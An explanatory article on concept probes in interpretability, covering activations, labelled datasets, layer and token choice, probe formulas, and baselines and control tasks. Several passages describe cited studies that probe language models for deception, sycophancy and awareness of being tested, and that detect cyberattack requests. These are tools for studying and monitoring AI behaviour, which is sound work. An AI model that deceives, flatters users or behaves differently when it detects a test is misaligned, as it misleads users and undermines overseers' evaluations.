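# Probing neural networks for abstract concepts, and what a probe leaves unexplained

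## What a concept probe is and what it is asked to show

A concept probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the numbers a neural network computes internally, to find out whether those numbers encode a human concept. The concept might be the tense of a verb, the truth of a sentence or a threat on a chessboard. Probing developed around 2015, when language-processing systems had started to work well but researchers understood little about how they worked internally. It is now one of the most widely used tools in interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. A probe is quick to train and gives a single score, but researchers have argued for years about what they can conclude from that score.

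### Activations as points in a space

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights that were fixed during training, and passes a new list on. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces a separate list of activations for each token.

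Most current language models are transformers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe the core of a transformer as a running sum. Each token has a vector, the residual stream, which starts out as a list of numbers standing for the token itself. Two kinds of component then read from it and add to it at every layer. Attention mostly moves information between tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms what has arrived at one token. Leaving out a rescaling step, one layer does this:

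new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The vector at layer 10 is therefore the starting vector plus everything that ten layers of components have added. What an early layer adds can remain in the vector many layers later, where another component can use it or a probe can read it.

GPT-2-medium, a small and much-studied language model, has 24 layers and a residual stream of 1,024 numbers per token. These numbers fix a point in a 1,024-dimensional space, just as two numbers fix a point on a map, and distance and direction work there much as they do on the map. If the activations for one kind of sentence fall mostly on one side of a flat boundary and those for another kind fall mostly on the other, the two kinds differ along the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Most probes look for a direction of this sort.

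Some researchers look for one neuron per concept, that is, a single number in the list. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) divides the literature into methods that explain single neurons and methods that explain whole layers. Looking for single neurons is simpler, but many of them respond to several concepts that seem unrelated. A probe avoids this problem by using the whole list at once.

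### Concepts, and what makes one abstract

Barez and colleagues define a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that stays recognisable from one context to another. "Financial institution" is a concept in this sense, but the word "bank" is not, because it can mean a lender or the side of a river. A concept does not need a name. A network may well rely on units of information that people have no words for, though most research deals with concepts people can name. Probing depends on these more than other methods do, because someone must be able to sort examples by the concept before a probe can be trained.

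An abstract concept is a property of an input or situation that no single word, pixel or token marks. Truth is an example. A text search can determine whether a sentence contains the word "Paris", but not whether the sentence is true. "Paris is the capital of France" is true and "Paris is the capital of Italy" is false, but the word "Italy" does not mark a sentence as false, because "Rome is the capital of Italy" is true. A threat in chess is also an abstract concept, since it depends on how several pieces stand in relation to each other. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) makes the same point about pictures, where a concept can be spread over the whole image, so a map of the important pixels does not show whether the concept mattered.

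Abstract concepts are the ones most worth probing for. If a network's activations separate sentences that contain "Paris" from those that do not, that is hardly news, as the word was in the input. If they separate true sentences from false ones, the network has probably worked something out. (Probably, because a batch of true sentences may share some other property that the probe has picked up instead.)

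### The parts of a probe

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the standard formal account. A network *f*, already trained for a separate purpose, takes an input *x* and produces activations *f*ₗ(*x*) at layer *l*. A probe *g* then predicts a property *z* from those activations. A probing study thus involves two models, each with its own dataset, and the probe's score depends on all four.

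Researchers run inputs through the network, record its activations, and train the probe on them while keeping the network's weights frozen. If the weights could change, a good score would mean little, since the network could have learned the concept during the study.

A probe also needs a way of assigning each input the correct value of the concept, which Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a labelling function. This can be a human annotator, a database, or a program that implements the rules of chess. It determines what the probe is trained to detect, and it is easy to leave vague. For example, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used labelled internet comments that the model read. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), a separate classifier scored the model's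 own replies to produce the labels, and the activations came from the tokens of the reply, not the prompt. People would call both of these "toxicity probes", but the first concerns what the model has read and the second what it is writing, so the two labelling functions would give opposite labels when a model answers abuse with courtesy.

The classifier itself is usually small, and very often linear. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. For a yes-or-no concept, logistic regression turns the sum into a probability:

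*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of learned weights, and *b* is the constant. Since *w* has as many entries as *h*, it defines a direction in the activation space, called the concept direction. The probe measures how far along this direction an input lies.

Last, the researchers test the probe on examples they kept out of its training. A classifier with a thousand weights can fit a few hundred examples by chance, so only held-out examples show whether it has found a pattern. If the probe does well enough on them, judged against baselines and controls, the concept is decodable from that layer by that kind of probe.

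### Where the method came from

Belinkov traces probing to two 2015 papers about word embeddings. These are fixed vectors, one per word, that a program computes from which words appear near each other in large bodies of text. Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, trained linear classifiers on the vectors of single words in seven languages to predict part of speech, gender, case, tense and a few other properties. With one popular type of vector, the classifiers predicted part of speech with about 94% accuracy. Köhn had a good reason to use linear classifiers, which is that they can succeed only if the members of each class lie together in one undivided region of the space. Their success is therefore evidence about the vectors and not only about the classifier. The method's accuracy was limited because a word like "put" has the same vector in the present tense and the past.

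Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, trained logistic regressions to predict facts about countries, taken from a database, from the vectors of the countries' names. They tested the regressions on countries not used in training. For numerical facts, they measured how far a prediction put a country from its correct place in a ranking of all countries. Predictions of latitude and longitude were typically off by 7% of the list, compared with 30% for guessing the average, and predictions of GDP per capita by 11%, compared with 27%. For the numeric country code in the ISO standard, which is close to arbitrary, the regression did worse than guessing. It predicted telephone calling codes well, though they look just as arbitrary, because they follow geography. Codes beginning with 2 belong to Africa, and codes beginning with 4 to western and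 northern Europe.

A year later, Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, applied the idea to every layer of deep image networks. They compared their probes to thermometers placed throughout the network to take readings without disturbing it. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, a linear probe on the raw pixels got the category wrong 99% of the time. The error was 94% after the first block of layers and fell almost steadily to 31% after the last. Each layer only transforms what it receives, so later layers cannot hold more information about the photograph than the pixels did, but a linear classifier can extract the category from them more easily. Whether information is "decodable" therefore depends on the kind of probe. A sufficiently powerful classifier, such as another image network, could in principle get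 the category from the pixels.

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced concepts that were not among the network's own categories. To define "striped", a user collects pictures of striped things, sometimes as few as 30, and random pictures for contrast. A linear classifier separates the network's activations for the two sets, and the vector perpendicular to its boundary is the "concept activation vector". Besides reading the concept from the activations, Kim and colleagues calculated how the network's score for "zebra" would change if the activations moved slightly towards "striped".

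### Two routes into a network

There are two ways to explain a network's internals. Sharkey and colleagues call one reverse engineering, in which the researcher splits the network into components, works out what each component does, and then tests that description. In the other, concept-based interpretability, the researcher starts with a concept the network might use and looks for components that match it. Probing is a concept-based method. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) call the first approach bottom-up and the second top-down.

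Researchers who start from a concept have a large practical advantage because they know from the outset what the result will mean. A direction found by a truth probe is already labelled, whereas a component found by taking a network apart may have no clear description. But a probe can only find what somebody thought to look for. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that had learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces). People would do this by adding and carrying, but the network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, and researchers understood this only afterwards. A probe for "carry the one" would have been a reasonable experiment, but it would have missed the method the network used.

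Reverse engineering a network aims to find a circuit, which is a set of connected components that together produce a given result. A standard example is a pair of attention heads (units that move information between tokens) that together continue a repeated pattern. One head marks each token with the token that came before it. A later head uses these marks to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. Unlike this step-by-step account, a probe result shows that a property can be read at a particular place in the network.

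### Three questions

Studies of concepts in networks ask three things, and a good deal of confusion comes from answering one and reporting another.

Can the concept be decoded? This is what a probe tests directly, and a held-out score with suitable controls answers it.

A network uses a concept if changing the concept's representation changes the network's behaviour in the way the concept predicts. A probe's score cannot establish this, because researchers train the probe separately and it plays no part in the network's computation. Belinkov remarks that early probing work largely assumed that networks use the information probes find. A probe can score well where the network does not use the concept and poorly where it does. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both results in image transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately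 from the tokens covering the objects, but swapping in activations from another image at those tokens no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, the same kind of swap flipped the answer, although probes there recovered little about the count.

Explaining how a network computes a concept would require a circuit, or something like one, that shows which components produce the representation, what they produce it from, and what later components do with it. Evidence that the network uses the representation does not provide this explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two further gaps. Showing that a component matters for a behaviour does not establish what role it plays, and knowing the roles of several components does not establish how they depend on one another.

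Suppose a language model is given a newspaper report that quotes a stream of abuse, and it continues the report politely. A probe on its activations classifies the text as toxic and is reliable on new texts, so toxicity is decodable. The polite continuation does not show whether the model uses this information. The model might write neutrally because it detects the abuse, in which case removing the toxicity direction from its activations would change what it writes. Or it might be polite only because newspapers are, in which case removing the direction would change nothing. The probe scores and outputs could be identical in both cases. Even in the first case, we would not yet know whether the model reacts to swear words or to hostility as such, or how this reaction makes an insult less likely to come next.

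In a real case close to this one, Lee and colleagues trained a probe on GPT-2-medium that told toxic comments from harmless ones with 94% accuracy. They then gave the model 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic output and subtracted the probe's direction from the residual stream as it wrote. The average toxicity score of the output fell from 0.453 to 0.245. This is evidence that the direction affects the model's behaviour, but not necessarily through a judgement about toxicity. They made the subtraction at the last layer, and the words the direction most favours are obscenities, so much of the drop may come from making those words less likely.

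They also trained the model to prefer harmless continuations, which lowered the score to 0.208, and then investigated how the training had worked. Each MLP layer has a set of fixed vectors, which it adds to the residual stream in amounts that depend on what the stream currently contains. Some of these vectors promote insults. Training left them almost unchanged, so the model still had the means to produce abuse, but many small adjustments across the layers had shifted the stream so that it triggered those vectors less. The researchers used the probe to find the vectors, by searching for weights that pointed in the same direction as the probe. The explanation came from comparing weights and activations before and after training.

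## Building a probe: examples, layers and classifier

Fitting a linear probe is quick, but most of the work in a probing study goes into choosing and labelling examples and deciding which of the network's activations the probe should read. These choices can almost completely change the direction found for a concept while the probe's score stays high.

### Turning a concept into labelled examples

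The labelling function needs a written rule because some cases are difficult. If the concept is "yellow belly" in photographs of birds, someone has to decide whether a picture counts when the species has a yellow belly but the bird has its back to the camera. De Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025), in *On the Performance of Concept Probing*, decided that it does not, and relabelled part of a well-known bird dataset by what is visible in each picture. They found that about 18% of the original labels for their concepts were wrong, nearly always because an annotator had marked an absent attribute as present.

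The examples should differ in the concept and in as little else as possible. If the positive examples come from newspapers and the negative ones from novels, a probe can get a perfect score by detecting newspapers. The usual remedy is to use matched pairs, inputs that differ only in the concept, so that whatever they share largely cancels in the comparison. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, used such pairs for deception. In each pair, the assistant's reply is the same unfinished statement of fact, for instance about the planet Pluto, and only the instruction at the start differs, describing the assistant as honest in one case and deceptive in the other. The probe reads only the tokens of the reply (7 of 56 in one pair), because the instruction contains the word "deceptive", which would reveal the label. These pairs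 isolate the effect of an instruction to deceive, and a model that deceives for some other reason may not produce the same activations.

Many abstract concepts can't be added or removed with such a small edit. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) wanted probes for ambition, envy, democracy and investigation. They took 30,000 short passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, as templates. For each template, a language model wrote one example with the concept and one without it, both in roughly the template's grammatical form. The model then relabelled every example using a separate prompt, which the researchers had refined until it was right on more than 90% of at least 360 hand-labelled examples. They kept only pairs whose two examples received opposite labels, which left 11,854 examples for ambition. In one pair, the example with ambition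 is "I aim to reach a million followers this year" and the one without it is "I need the followers to see this". The two sentences are only loosely matched, so a probe could partly distinguish them by words like "aim" and "million" alone.

The negative examples define the concept as much as the positive ones do. In Bajwa and Poesio's data on sycophancy, a professor states a belief, and the assistant's reply is sycophantic if it agrees with a false claim. If every negative example were a disagreement, the probe could learn to detect agreement instead, so in 29% of the negatives the assistant agrees with a true claim. Negatives that resemble the positives in everything but the concept are called hard negatives. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used them to train probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, because requests from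 people defending a system look much the same.

Using opposites as negative examples changes what a probe measures. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, used about 250 pairs for each of 17 concepts. Human raters found that for three of these (moral valence, causation and deception), many negatives expressed the opposite of the concept rather than its absence. A probe trained on morally good against morally bad passages measures where a passage lies between good and bad, not whether it has any moral content. Such a probe can still score well because opposites are easy to separate, so someone has to read the pairs to find the problem.

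The test examples should differ from the training examples in topic or template. A random split can put near copies of the same sentence in both sets, and a probe that has memorised one will then get the other right. Bajwa and Poesio split their data so that no fact appeared in both sets, but relied more on tests on a different subject. They trained their sycophancy probes on claims about subjects such as cities, translations and companies, and tested them on arithmetic. Kramár and colleagues made every test set differ in kind from the training data, and found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Abdelwahab and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness that the same language model wrote their training and test examples, so any pattern in its writing about ambition appears in both.

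### How much depends on the dataset

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, showed how much a concept direction depends on the examples used to compute it. They took one image network, trained to recognise types of scene, and computed concept activation vectors for 32 concepts twice, using pictures from two public collections, ADE20k and Pascal. The average AUC, which is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, was 92% on ADE20k and 88% on Pascal. Yet the cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged only about 0.08. For "rock" it was −0.02. The researchers suspected that the mix of pictures was responsible. For example, dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures but only 0.5% of the ADE20k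 ones.

Two probes with a low cosine may still detect the same thing, since many directions can separate the same examples in a space with hundreds of dimensions. But there is little reason to call either vector *the* rock direction of the network. To judge how low the cosine is, one can split one dataset in half, compute a direction from each half, and compare the two. Henry did this with concept directions and got an average cosine of 0.97 across seven language models, but only 0.76 in an eighth. If the cosine between two probes is well below the cosine between the halves, the disagreement is more than noise in the estimate.

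Labelled data is often the main expense of a probing study, but a few hundred examples may be enough. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues trained five kinds of probe on eight image networks. With 250 training examples, the probes averaged 97.3% of their best accuracy. For concepts relevant to the network's own task, accuracy levelled off at about 200 examples. Irrelevant concepts needed more examples, and probes for them were still less accurate. Reusing images from the network's training set made no significant difference in the two datasets where the researchers could test this.

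Wrong labels did more damage. Flipping 20% of the labels at random reduced accuracy by 9.3% in relative terms, while training on the bird dataset's original labels, which had slightly fewer errors, reduced it by 13.1%. Random errors partly cancel out, but the annotators' errors nearly all went in one direction, and a probe can learn a consistent mistake as part of the concept. All these figures come from image classifiers, so they are only a starting point for probing a language model for envy. A plot of accuracy against the number of training examples will show whether more data would help.

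A probe finds only concepts that someone thought to label, and the obvious label does not always match how the network represents the concept. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes that had to tell black pieces from white ones were right only 62–75% of the time. When researchers relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours" from the perspective of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%. If they had tried only the first labels, they might have concluded that the network did not represent the board linearly.

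### Choosing a layer

Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token. A 50-token text therefore gives 1,600 vectors that a probe could read, not counting the initial embeddings.

The standard way to choose a layer is a layer sweep, in which the researcher trains a separate probe at every layer and plots the scores. The researcher should choose the best layer using validation data that is separate from both the training and test examples. Otherwise, for a 32-layer model, the reported score is the highest of 32 attempts and will slightly overstate how well the probe performs.

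When researchers compare probes across layers, those in the middle of the network often do best. Lee, Canby and colleagues list studies in which probes for sentiment and political perspective did best in the middle layers, and probes for place and time stopped improving about halfway up. A study of six concepts, including refusal and sycophancy, found that the 15th of 28 layers worked best. But the middle layers are not always best. For ambition in Llama-3-8B, Abdelwahab and colleagues got 81% at layer 1, 91% at layer 15 and 92% at layer 32.

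The score can stay nearly level while the direction changes. Henry followed 17 concepts through 29 language models, computing a separate direction at each layer. For each concept, he identified stretches of layers in which the separation between positive and negative examples rose to a peak and then fell. The directions at the first and last layers of a stretch had an average cosine of only 0.285. Some of this difference may be noise, because estimates are less reliable at the start of a stretch, but the split-half figure of 0.97 suggests that most of it is real. Each layer adds to the residual stream, and this can change the difference between the two classes.

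Henry also tested whether it is best to take the direction just after a stretch ends, once the direction has settled. Directions taken there beat directions from the peak in 69% of cases, but they beat directions from other layers at a similar depth in only 53%, which is no better than chance. The advantage came from being later in the network rather than from the settling point itself. A researcher should fit a new probe at each layer and test any direction taken from another layer before relying on it.

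### Choosing tokens

In most language models, attention only looks backwards, so a token's activations can reflect the words before it but not those after it. The last token is the only one that can draw on the whole text, which makes it a common choice. The alternative is pooling, which combines several tokens into one score. Let *h*ⱼ stand for the activations at token *j* and *n* for the number of tokens. Three common rules are:

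- Mean: score = (1/*n*) Σⱼ *w* · *h*ⱼ
- Maximum: score = maxⱼ (*w* · *h*ⱼ)
- Attention: score = Σⱼ *a*ⱼ (*v* · *h*ⱼ), where *a*ⱼ = exp(*q* · *h*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*q* · *h*ₖ)

In the attention rule, the probe learns a vector *q*, which determines how much each token counts, and a vector *v*, which serves as the concept direction.

Averaging works well for a property that runs through the whole text, but less well when the evidence is in one sentence of a long document. Abdelwahab and colleagues tested this with 32-sentence stories in which ambition appeared in only two sentences. The last-token probe's score, computed after every word, rose and fell with the concept. The pattern disappeared when they used a running average of all the activations so far. Taking the maximum avoids this dilution, but a single odd token can trigger the probe. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*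 (2025) includes a compromise that averages over a short sliding window and takes the highest average. Kramár and colleagues found that attention probes raised too many false alarms on long inputs, and got better results with rules that take a maximum over tokens or windows.

Averaging token vectors can also make a concept look more abstract than it is. At layer 0, before any attention or MLP has acted, Abdelwahab and colleagues' probe for ambition already reached 87% on the averaged vectors, which at that point are little more than a list of the words in the text. The last token alone gave about 50% at the same layer, as expected.

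*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes a problem with averaging activations over all the tokens in a contrast pair, which is two copies of a claim that differ only in the final token. Activations depend only on the current and earlier tokens, so they are identical in both copies until the final token and cancel in the subtraction. The difference between the two averages is therefore the last-token difference divided by the length of the text, which shrinks the signal for long claims. On 5,030 true and false statements, the difference between averages and the last-token difference had a cosine similarity of 0.99999. Removing the division by length reduced the share of statements that a difference-of-means probe classified as true from 66% to 55%.

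Inputs to chat models also contain formatting tokens that mark where each turn begins and ends. In Bajwa and Poesio's data on high-stakes situations, these made up 53% of the tokens in a training example and were identical in both classes. They left these tokens out of the pooling to avoid diluting the signal.

### Three formulas for a direction

Once every example has a single vector *h* and a label, the remaining step is to compute the direction *w*. Logistic regression chooses *w* and the constant *b* to make the observed labels as probable as possible. With *y* = 1 for positive examples, *y* = 0 for negative ones, and *p* for the probability that the probe gives to "positive", it minimises

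−Σ [*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)] + λ|*w*|²

The last term penalises large weights. Many directions can usually separate the training examples perfectly, so the strength of the penalty, λ, affects which direction the probe learns.

The difference of means needs no training at all. If *m*₁ is the average of the positive examples' activations and *m*₀ the average of the negative ones', then

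*w* = *m*₁ − *m*₀

The probe classifies a new example as positive if the example's score, *w* · *h*, exceeds the score of the midpoint between the two averages. Some papers call this a mass-mean probe.

The difference of means ignores how the activations vary within each class. The covariance-corrected version, which statisticians know as linear discriminant analysis, takes this into account:

*w* = *S*⁻¹(*m*₁ − *m*₀)

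Here *S* is the within-class covariance matrix. Its entries measure how much each activation varies, and how much each pair of activations varies together, among examples with the same label.

A small example shows what the correction does. In a hypothetical network with only two activations per input, *h*₁ and *h*₂, the positive examples are (3,1), (4,2) and (5,0), and the negative ones are (1,1), (0,2) and (2,0).

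The averages are *m*₁ = (4,1) and *m*₀ = (1,1), so the difference of means is (3,0). Only the direction matters, so we can shorten it to (1,0), which makes the score *h*₁. The midpoint between the averages is (2.5,1), so the threshold is 2.5.

The correction starts by subtracting each class's average from its members. This leaves (−1,0), (0,1) and (1,−1) for the positives and (0,0), (−1,1) and (1,−1) for the negatives. The squares of the first coordinates add up to 4, as do those of the second, and the products of the two coordinates add up to −3. Dividing by 4 (six points minus two estimated averages) gives a matrix *S* with 1 on the diagonal and −0.75 elsewhere. Its inverse has 16/7 on the diagonal and 12/7 elsewhere. Multiplying the inverse by (3,0) gives (48/7, 36/7), which points in the direction (4,3). The new threshold is the midpoint's score, 4 × 2.5 + 3 × 1 = 13.

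| Example | Label | Difference of means: *h*₁ (threshold 2.5) | Covariance-corrected: 4*h*₁ + 3*h*₂ (threshold 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3,1) | positive | 3 | 15 |
| (4,2) | positive | 4 | 22 |
| (5,0) | positive | 5 | 20 |
| (1,1) | negative | 1 | 7 |
| (0,2) | negative | 0 | 6 |
| (2,0) | negative | 2 | 8 |
| (2,3) | new | 2: negative | 17: positive |

Both probes classify all six examples correctly, but they disagree about the new point (2,3). Within each class, *h*₁ tends to fall by 0.75 when *h*₂ rises by 1, so at *h*₂ = 3 we expect an *h*₁ of about −0.5 for a negative example and about 2.5 for a positive one. The new point's *h*₁ is 2, which is much closer to the positive value. The difference of means labels the point negative because it gives *h*₂ no weight.

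Logistic regression can classify the new point either way, depending on the strength of its penalty. With a very heavy penalty, its direction approaches the difference of means, and it classifies the point as negative. With almost no penalty, its direction approaches the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes, which is (1,1) with a threshold of 3, and it classifies the point as positive. The six examples cannot show which classification is correct, because none of them has an *h*₂ above 2. Test examples of the same kind could not show it either, which is one more reason to test on examples of a different kind.

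The correction is harder to use in a real network. For a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, *S* has about 8.4 million distinct entries. When estimated from only a few hundred examples, *S* has no inverse, so researchers have to stabilise it first, for example by adding a constant to its diagonal. Even then, the correction may fit noise in the sample. The difference of means is cruder but requires estimating far fewer numbers.

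### Comparisons of the methods

Bajwa and Poesio compared logistic regression with the difference of means on three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, combining each with last-token, mean and attention pooling. They tested each method as a detector. For most combinations they also tested steering, which means adding the direction to the activations to push the model towards the behaviour. Earlier studies had suggested that logistic regression works best for detection and the difference of means for steering. This held for deception and awareness of high stakes, but the reverse was true for sycophancy, apparently partly because of the data. The best pooling rule and layer also varied with the behaviour, so a result for one concept is only weak evidence about another.

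More elaborate methods of finding a direction are not necessarily more accurate. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) compared linear probes with Recursive Feature Machines at recognising sentences about environmental, social or governance matters in company reports and news, using the activations of four language models. Recursive Feature Machines fit a nonlinear predictor to the activations, find the directions along which its predictions change most, and use those as concept vectors. The linear probes were more accurate in every comparison. On social matters the best probe reached 92.2% and the best concept vector 86.8%, while on environmental matters the gap was only about one point. These figures favour the probes somewhat because the probes had more training sentences, but the probes were still more accurate when both methods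 used the same sentences. The probes also combined readings from nearly every layer, so their success is not evidence for any single direction.

### Linear or nonlinear

A nonlinear probe usually adds one hidden layer:

*p* = σ(*v* · ReLU(*Ah* + *c*) + *b*)

The matrix *A* and the vector *c* produce a set of intermediate values, ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and σ turns a score into a probability, as in logistic regression. This kind of probe can detect combinations that no weighted sum can, such as "exactly one of these two conditions holds".

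The main argument for linear probes is that if one can read a concept from the activations, the next layer could read it in the same way, because attention and MLP layers both begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream (after a rescaling step). A linear probe also gives a direction that researchers can later remove or add. Its success is better evidence about the activations, as Köhn argued, because a large nonlinear probe might work out the concept from simpler features. Control tasks help to measure that risk.

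Nonlinear probes make most sense for detecting a concept when nobody needs to know how the network stores it. Kramár and colleagues' best probes, which were nonlinear, classified prompts about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. The probes' quality varied noticeably with the random seed used in training, so the researchers trained many and picked the best on validation data. In de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues' comparison on image networks, a small nonlinear probe was significantly more accurate than the other four kinds of probe on seven of the eight networks. However, it also chose its inputs from several layers, so nonlinearity may not account for all of its advantage.

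It makes sense to fit a linear probe first, then a small nonlinear one. If the nonlinear probe does much better on held-out data, the concept may be present in a form that no single direction captures, or the probe may be computing part of the concept itself.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Linear probes are popular in large part because of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify a linear method, without testing it.

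In its strong form, the hypothesis says that every concept a network uses is a direction. Several findings count against this. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. A linear probe can still pick out Tuesday, because a straight line can separate any one point on a circle from the rest, but no single direction puts the days in order. A recurrent network, which reads its input one step at a time, stored the position of a token in nested shells. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that circular arrangements can arise when a network compresses features that are each linear on their own, so the circles may be weaker evidence than they look.

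The weak form of the hypothesis is only that some concepts are directions. Many results support this, including those for sentiment, truthfulness and the latitude of places. But as Lee, Canby and colleagues point out, no experiment could refute it, since a defender can always reply that a counterexample was not one of the "some". They suggest the narrower claim that, for a given model, layer, labelled concept and kind of input, a linear function of the activations predicts the labels with an average error below a stated limit. A linear probe tests this claim directly, so a probing study does not need to assume the hypothesis, only to test one instance of it.

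Researchers found a linear relation between the activations for countries and those for their capitals, but not between those for companies and their chief executives. Linear relations tended to appear where the two names often occur together in the training data. The mathematical arguments for linear structure apply only to the last layer, and no one yet knows why it is often clearest in the middle layers.

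A linear probe may not read concepts cleanly even when a network stores them as directions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats linear storage and linear reading as separate claims, and finds a measurable gap between what linear and nonlinear decoders can recover. A network can store more features than it has dimensions, but their directions must then overlap, so a reading along one picks up traces of the others.

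Concepts with many values, such as "animal" or "country", may need more than one direction. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of locating six such concepts in four language models, and judged each by whether steering with it produced text about the concept. Flat regions of several dimensions, each with its own starting point in the space, worked more reliably than single directions. Most of the improvement came from the starting point, which a direction alone does not specify.

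## Judging the score: baselines and controls

A probe's 95% accuracy on held-out examples may be only weak evidence that the network represents the concept. If 95% of the examples lack the concept, always answering "no" is just as accurate. If the positive examples contain words that the negative ones lack, a program that counts words may do as well without any neural network.

A probe's score should be compared with other scores for the same concept on the same data. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the speech model wav2vec2. The probes identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy (the average over classes) and the speech sound with 70.3%. These scores don't show that the speaker's identity makes up more of what the model represents, because they have no common scale.

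### Four comparisons

The simplest baseline is majority-class accuracy, the accuracy of always predicting the most common label. It is 50% when there are equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Chance-level AUC is 0.5 regardless of class balance.

Another baseline is a classifier trained on the raw input. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares its probes for unsafe prompts with logistic regressions trained only on features of the text, such as how often each word occurs. The gap between the two scores measures how much the network's processing helps a classifier of that kind. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires one of its probes for moral content to beat a word-count classifier by at least 10 points. Cruder baselines are worth running too. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language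 Models* (2025) compares probes that detect whether a prompt is a test with rules based only on the prompt's length or on special tokens.

The text classifier should be about as powerful as the probe. A large language model reading the same text could match almost any probe, but that would not make the probe's result worthless.

The third comparison is the same probe on the same network with random weights. Probes often do well on such a network even though it has learned nothing, because each word still has its own vector and random layers preserve much of the information about which word it is. The probe can then learn which words go with which label. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, tested this on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers on top of its word vectors. They kept the trained word vectors and randomised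 everything above them. A probe for parts of speech on the first layer reached 97.8% with the trained weights and 95.7% with the random ones, so training above the word vectors added about two points. For the type of phrase that a group of words forms, the scores were 86.4% and 77.6%.

Last, researchers can shuffle the labels and train the probe again. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) does this for a probe that sorts the evidence available to a language model into three classes. Accuracy across 13 models was 69–91% with the real labels and averaged 33.2% with shuffled ones, which is chance. This rules out some mistakes in the test procedure, such as scoring the probe on its own training examples, but not much else, because a word-count classifier or a probe on a random network would also drop to chance with shuffled labels.

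Replacing the probe's direction with a random one is a similarly weak control. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports an AUC near 0.5 for random directions at every layer of six models. So a random direction does not separate the two classes, but a probe trained on a network with random weights still might.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Shuffling labels one example at a time leaves a probe with nothing to learn, so it can't show how much the probe is able to learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, randomised the labels one word at a time instead. Their control task for part-of-speech tagging works as follows:

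1. List every distinct word in the dataset.
2. Draw a random tag for each word, with the same frequencies as the real tags. "Cat" might become a preposition.
3. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, in the training and test data alike, whatever the context.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the new tags.

A probe can get these tags right only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. On words that did not occur in training, it can only guess. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on ELMo's first layer, with 45 tags and 39,832 training sentences:

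| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe beats the linear one by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones. It can memorise so much that its 97.3% could come largely from learning which tag each word usually takes. Low selectivity shows that the probe was capable of this, but does not prove that it happened. The linear probe also memorised enough to get 71% of the random tags right.

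Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely reduced accuracy on the real task and made the probe much more selective. Dropout, a popular way to constrain a network by switching off random units during training, did not improve selectivity. On a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, the large nonlinear probe scored 92.3% on the real labels and 93.0% on random ones.

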